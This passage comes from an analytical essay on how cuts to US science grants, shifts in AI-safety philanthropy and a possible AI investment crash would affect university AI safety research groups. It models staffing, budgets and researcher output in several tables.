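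A former quantitative trader gave a harsher version in 2026. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes how he used Anthropic's model to build a database of nearly 4,000 papers. He concluded that most were not substantive and that their authors were playing an academic game for citations and a good job. He also complained that academics present results on models more than a year old as if they were current. But he had been in the field for only about a month and did not say how he judged substance. He also found the database helpful for planning his own projects.

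One critic, commenting on the 2023 post, agreed with nearly all of this but still thought universities mattered. The commenter expected most academic safety research to be short-term, flawed or even harmful, but guessed that 0.05 percent of it could prove critical, because universities are so large. On that guess, about one of the 2,328 conference papers could matter a great deal. Someone would still have to notice it, which gives some support to the trader's case for a searchable database.

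Tenure protects a professor who spends five years on control or agent foundations, but the professor's students still need accepted papers to get their next job. A professor who cares about them will steer at least some of their work towards subjects that conferences accept.

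## What a funding slump would cut, and whether the rest could carry the field

Most of the students who write safety papers live on grants that end unless renewed. Donors and governments supply most of this money. Investors in AI companies have made several of the main donors rich, and they also pay for the salaries that draw professors out of universities. A fall in funding lasting several years would do different damage depending on which of these sources it hit.

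| What falls | Permanent posts | Students and postdocs | Industry pay | Begun by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Existing posts safe, fewer new chairs | Postdocs and centre staff lose their jobs first | Unchanged | No |
| Public science budgets | Existing posts mostly safe, more hiring freezes | Fewer doctoral places | Unchanged, so it still draws professors away | Yes, in the United States |
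| AI investment | Departments have less reason to hire in AI | Gifts shrink as donors' shares fall | Falls, so fewer professors leave | No |

### Cuts in American public science

The National Science Foundation (NSF) made about 8,650 awards in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, the fewest since 1985 (Ross 2026, *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations*). Ross, who writes for Grant Witness, a project that tracks federal grants, warned in June that 2026 was on track to be the worst year in more than half a century. By 5 July, NSF had made only 2,179 grants, compared with an average of 5,865 by that date in 2021–24 (Agarwal 2026, *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery*).

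The pace then picked up, so 2026 was less bad than Ross feared. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reports that NSF had made 6,200 grants by 17 September, compared with 8,600 a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. NSF had committed $6.3 billion, down from $8.1 billion. It does not have to return this year's unspent money to the Treasury, so some of it could still reach researchers.

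Congress did not order these cuts. It gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026, about 3 percent less than in 2024. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the agency held back $1.4 billion of research money, about a fifth of its main research budget. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, found that NSF's spending plans for 2024 and 2026 both put the research account at $7,176.5 million, but the six directorates that fund the traditional sciences, including computing, lost $860 million, or 16 percent. Congress had said no directorate should fall more than 5 percent below its 2024 level, but all six did. Eos' *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets* (2026) reports that hundreds of programmes lost up to 30 percent of their budgets.

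Only the technology and partnerships directorate grew, by 46 percent. Its new X-Labs scheme offers teams $10 million to $50 million a year under contracts with milestones. An assistant professor with five students could not realistically bid for one.

Computing did better than most subjects. By early July, NSF's computing directorate had made 474 grants, 43 percent below its usual 838, while the agency as a whole was 63 percent below its usual number. The social sciences directorate had made 38 grants instead of its usual 357, and NSF leaders have told staff that they will dissolve it. Political scientists who study AI governance therefore face deeper cuts than computer scientists who study alignment, though they need less outside money.

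Agarwal's article appeared on the website of the Association of American Universities, which lobbies for funding for leading research universities. It reports that many of these universities are running out of the "bridge" money that supports researchers between grants, and that some have reduced graduate enrolment. At one university, successful NSF proposals now wait 395 days for an award. At another, NSF told a researcher that it would fund two proposals in spring 2025, but the money never came and the researcher had to lay off a senior postdoc. The association chose these cases to make a point, and the officials who supplied them are anonymous. But the cases are consistent with the independent grant counts and with the fall in new doctoral students that computing departments reported for 2025.

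By contrast, NSF awarded a record 2,599 graduate fellowships in 2026. Each pays tuition and $37,000 a year for three years, according to Scientific American, and the student keeps the fellowship if the supervisor's grants end. But the White House had requested only enough money for about 800 (AIP, 2026), so the number may fall.

How long the slump continues depends partly on Congress, which has to settle the 2027 budget by 11 December. The president asked for $3.96 billion for NSF, less than half the 2026 figure. The House backs a 20 percent cut, while the Senate's draft includes a modest increase (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Even if the Senate prevails, universities cannot count on the money, since NSF held back funds in 2026 that Congress had approved.

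Some public money is moving towards safety. AI Forge, a joint programme of NSF and DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds university research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance through one-year awards of about $1.5 million. In Britain, the government, donors and companies jointly fund alignment grants from a pool of more than £27 million. But at least 12 of the 19 professors on both lists of safety faculty work in the United States, where a few large awards are a poor substitute for a dependable supply of ordinary grants.

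### Philanthropy is growing, but less of it is easy for universities to get

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much each main donor gave to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
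| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |

The total more than triples. Some money is counted twice because several funders give through one another, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks, such as pandemics. Even if the true 2026 figure were half as large, it would be well above the 2025 figure.

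The funding is less diverse than the number of funders suggests. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna are the main source of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and is paying for part of a new fund, Lightcone Commons. If he stopped giving or lost much of his fortune, the amounts in several rows of the table would fall together.

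Some of the programmes that suit professors best have stopped or stalled. The Future of Life Institute has paused its PhD fellowship while it reviews the scheme, and is not taking applications this autumn. Schmidt Sciences, which concentrates on academic research, closed applications for three AI safety grant competitions in 2026. It had meant to decide two of them by the summer, but had announced no winners in any of them by 1 November. The head of its AI safety programme left in July for the OpenAI Foundation, which has no application process for safety researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August, and a successor expects to give $4 million this year.

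A professor can therefore be short of money during a boom. Much of the new money goes to organisations outside universities, such as Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving has promised more than $70 million over two years. Manifund does not record what share goes to universities, so its figures don't show whether academic safety research as a whole gained or lost money.

### AI investment and the donors' wealth

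The next wave of gifts depends on the price of AI shares. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Stan worried that funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies would then rise and fall with those companies' valuations.

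Anthropic has since listed, at a record $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring, so much of the expected windfall is still unrealised. An 80 percent fall in the share price would reduce the founders' pledge to about $22 billion. They have not said how much of it would go to AI safety.

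Nobody knows how likely such a fall is. For *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked roughly five people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading companies were to lose 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One said that Anthropic's model Claude had estimated 10 percent, and that their own guess would have been higher. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who pays for much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have a lot of their wealth in AI. These are informal guesses, but they come from people whose own organisations would suffer from such a fall.

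Another of Chen's commenters suggested that safety funding would be worth much less after a crash, presumably because dangerous systems would then be further away. A delay would make each year's research less urgent, but it would also give slow academic research more time to be useful, so money for long projects might be worth more.

A crash would also help universities keep and recruit researchers, because companies would hire less. Fewer professors would leave than the 3 or 4 percent a year estimated from census records, and some company researchers would apply for academic jobs. But deans approve AI posts partly because AI is booming. The dean who got five searches past Harvard's hiring freeze did so with a pitch about AI that would be less persuasive after a crash.

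Permanent posts probably fare worst when public money is scarce and companies are still recruiting heavily, because professors then struggle to pay their students and have good reason to leave. American universities are in that position now, though generous philanthropy makes it bearable for those who can get it.

### What one group would lose

A typical university safety group has about seven people, perhaps a professor, five doctoral students and a postdoc. The table below shows the yearly budget of such a group led by the Berkeley assistant professor from the first section.

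| Item | Yearly cost | Usual payer | Left if every grant ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's nine-month salary | $122,100 | University | $122,100 |
| Professor's summer pay | $40,700 | Grants | 0 |
| Five doctoral students | $265,000 | Grants | $79,500 |
| One postdoc | $80,000 | Grants | 0 |
| Computing | $140,000 | Grants | 0 |
| Total | $647,800 | | $201,600 |

Each student costs $53,000, the amount of an NSF fellowship, which covers a $37,000 stipend and $16,000 paid to the university in place of tuition. The postdoc's $80,000 is the salary under the Future of Life Institute's postdoctoral fellowship. The computing figure is an assumption of eight high-end chips running all year at $2 an hour each. Groups that study small models or prove theorems would spend far less, and groups that train large models many times more.

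Grants pay for $525,700 of this budget, or 81 percent. They must also cover the university's charge for buildings and administration, which is often more than half of the direct costs. A charge of 50 percent on everything except tuition would raise the grant total to about $750,000. One AI Forge award would cover the group for two years if its terms allowed the professor to spread the money over that time.

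If the grants stopped, the department could keep some students by paying them to teach undergraduates. Suppose it found teaching posts for three of the five, and teaching took half their working time. The group's student research would fall to what one and a half full-time students could do, or 30 percent of what it had been. The university's money would cover the professor and the three students, but not experiments that need rented chips. The postdoc would have to find another job, and so would the other two students, before finishing their degrees.

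This would happen gradually, because most grants last several years and departments usually try to see existing students through to a degree. A professor who stopped recruiting would lose less than one student a year to graduation and might not notice the full effect until about 2032. The delay helps if the slump is short, but the damage from a long one would stay hidden until it left a gap in the supply of graduates that takes most of a decade to fill.

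### What a hundred groups would lose

The same reasoning works for the whole field. The research that professors and their students could still do in a slump is

work left = P × (t + s × f)

where P is the number of professors, t is the share of their own time that they spend on research, s is the number of students each one has, and f is the share of student funding that survives. The answer is in full-time equivalents (FTEs). Postdocs are left out, since they depend almost entirely on grants.

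If 100 professors each spend 40 percent of their time on research and have five students, the total with full funding is 100 × (0.4 + 5) = 540 FTEs. If 30 percent of the student funding survives, the total falls to 100 × (0.4 + 1.5) = 190. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. A hundred is the top of the earlier estimate of 30 to 100 professors and may well be too high. McAleese found only 131 FTEs in university groups doing technical safety work, which is closer to the 162 that the formula gives for 30 professors.

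| Student funding that survives (f) | 30 professors | 60 professors | 100 professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (1) | 162 | 324 | 540 |
| Seven-tenths (0.7) | 117 | 234 | 390 |
| Three-tenths (0.3) | 57 | 114 | 190 |
| None (0) | 12 | 24 | 40 |

The second row is a rough guess at what would happen if this year's American cuts lasted and nobody replaced the lost money. If public grants pay for two-thirds of the students, and those grants fall by 43 percent, as NSF's computing grants had by July, about 70 percent of student funding remains. The third row would require a much deeper slump, in which donors also withdrew.

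The result depends far more on students than on professors' own time. Raising f by a tenth adds half a student per professor, which is more than the 0.4 of a person that the professor contributes. The formula is crude because it counts a first-year student the same as a professor who has worked on the problem for twenty years. Still, a professor without students can read, think and write, but cannot run many experiments.

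The number of professors would not stay fixed either, and would shrink in any year when more of them left than universities hired. At the six hires a year assumed earlier, a field of 100 professors shrinks if more than 6 percent leave each year, and a field of 30 shrinks if more than 20 percent do.

In ordinary times, the departure rate is probably around 4 percent a year. About 2 percent of computing faculty retired in 2025, and roughly another 2.4 percent leave for companies each year, after subtracting those who return. A slump could double the departure rate, as assistant professors fail to get tenure and others change subject. The table starts with 100 professors and shows how many there would be after five years, including new hires.

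| Share who leave each year | Six hires a year | One hire a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 109 | 86 |
| 8 percent | 91 | 70 |
| 15 percent | 67 | 48 |

A hiring freeze does more damage than ordinary departures, but slowly. Even with one hire a year and double the usual departure rate, there would still be 70 professors after five years, about 66 of them from the original 100. If 30 percent of student funding survived, those 70 would account for 133 FTEs, about a quarter of the original 540. Most of the fall would come from the loss of students.

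The loss would therefore be fairly cheap to prevent. At $750,000 each, including the university's charge, 100 groups need $75 million a year, about 4 percent of what Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026. Donors could also protect the students before a slump begins. An endowment paying out 4.5 percent a year would need about $5.9 million to support five students permanently, or $590 million to do so for 100 professors. That is half a percent of what Anthropic's founders have pledged. The gift would need strict terms. Steven Byrnes worries that a university given money for a safety chair would spend it on work it had already planned, and that concern applies just as much to student places.

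### Three meanings of carrying the field

The lowest standard is that some people still work on the problems, teach them, and could advise anyone who returned to them. The permanent posts would almost certainly meet this standard. Thirty professors with no student funding would still do 12 FTEs of research, more than all the field's professors did in 2016. Ideas that only a few people study, such as control, are at greater risk. If those specialists changed jobs, most of their practical knowledge would be lost, though their papers would remain.

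Neural networks are the usual precedent. By the late 1990s most machine learning researchers preferred other methods, but a few people kept working on them, including Geoffrey Hinton at Toronto, Yoshua Bengio at Montréal, and Yann LeCun, who worked in AT&T's laboratories before he became a professor at NYU in 2003. Hinton and Bengio had permanent posts, so their salaries did not depend on choosing a fashionable subject. From 2004 a modest programme run by CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation, helped the group to meet and work together. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field soon returned to neural networks. This shows that a handful of people can keep a subject going for more than a decade, but it is a success picked in hindsight, and there must be many subjects that a few professors kept up and that never recovered. The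 revival also needed fast graphics chips and a huge collection of labelled images, which other people supplied. Delay also matters more for alignment than it did for neural networks, because a method for controlling dangerous AI is of little use if it arrives after the AI does.

Training successors is a harder test. At the ratios given earlier (7.4 students for each doctorate awarded in a year, and seven doctorates for each new assistant professor), 100 fully funded professors with five students each would produce about 68 doctorates a year, enough for nearly ten new professors. If 4 percent of the professors left each year, the field would need four replacements. With 30 percent of the student funding, it would produce about 20 doctorates a year, enough for three. About 40 percent of the funding would have to survive to replace everyone who left, or about 80 percent if departures doubled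 to 8 percent.

These thresholds are probably somewhat too strict. Professors such as David Duvenaud and Max Tegmark moved into safety from other subjects, and others could do the same. The supply of graduates also matters less while departments have few vacancies. Even so, the field would meet the thresholds in a mild slump but not in a deep one, and if it stayed below them for five or six years, it would have few new candidates when funding returned.

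Permanent posts fail the third test, keeping up the present volume of work, in every case. If 30 percent of student funding survived, professors and their students would make up 57 to 190 of the roughly 1,100 FTEs that McAleese estimated for 2025, or 5 to 17 percent. Even fully funded, 100 professors would cover about half. If philanthropy or public grants fell, AI companies would keep doing safety research and could supply much of the volume, but not the independent research. If AI investment crashed, the companies would probably cut their safety teams, and universities could not replace them.

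### The strongest reasons for hope and doubt

The best reason to expect the permanent posts to survive a slump is that grants do not pay tenured professors' regular salaries, and universities rarely dismiss them even in a crisis. Much safety work also needs little outside money. A lawyer, philosopher or theorist might have one student where a laboratory has five. By the same formula, if 30 percent of student funding survived, that person's group would keep half of its work, compared with 35 percent for the laboratory.

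A slump could also give some professors more time, since they would write fewer grant proposals and supervise fewer people, though a department short of money might ask them to teach more. AI agents could help too. If they added as much as Frazier and Chandar report for the median OpenAI researcher, 3.1 days of work per human day, a professor's work would rise from 0.4 of a person's to about 1.6 people's, nearly as much as the professor and the surviving students would do without agents. The real gain would be smaller, because universities would have to pay for the agents and OpenAI's staff use better models than the public can get. Agents would also not train successors.

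The first reason for doubt is that assistant professors cannot wait out a slump. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, David Krueger and Stephen Casper all have tenure decisions ahead of them, and their tenure committees will look at papers written mostly by students. Before the cuts, NSF funded about 26 percent of proposals. At that rate, an assistant professor who submits three has about a 40 percent chance of getting nothing. If the rate halved, that chance would rise to about 66 percent. The newest professors, who have the longest careers ahead of them, are therefore the most likely to lose their posts, and those losses would not show up in a count of tenured faculty until several years later.

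Tenured professors may change subject if safety funding falls. Most safety specialists in computer science are also machine learning researchers, and they could move to better-funded work on AI for medicine or materials without applying for a new job. Their universities would have no reason to object, and they might stay on the public lists of safety faculty for years. More money for safety, as at AI Forge, would draw people the other way, so the number who leave depends on how safety grants compare with those in neighbouring subjects. A general fall in science funding would therefore do less harm to the field than a fall in safety funding alone.

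The cost of experiments is the most serious problem for alignment and robustness. A professor who loses computing funds can still test small public models, and some findings will carry over to larger ones. But questions about deception or control may arise only in the most capable systems, and researchers who cannot afford to run those systems have to depend on the companies that own them. Theory and governance would withstand a long slump much better than experimental work on frontier models, where AI safety currently has the most researchers.
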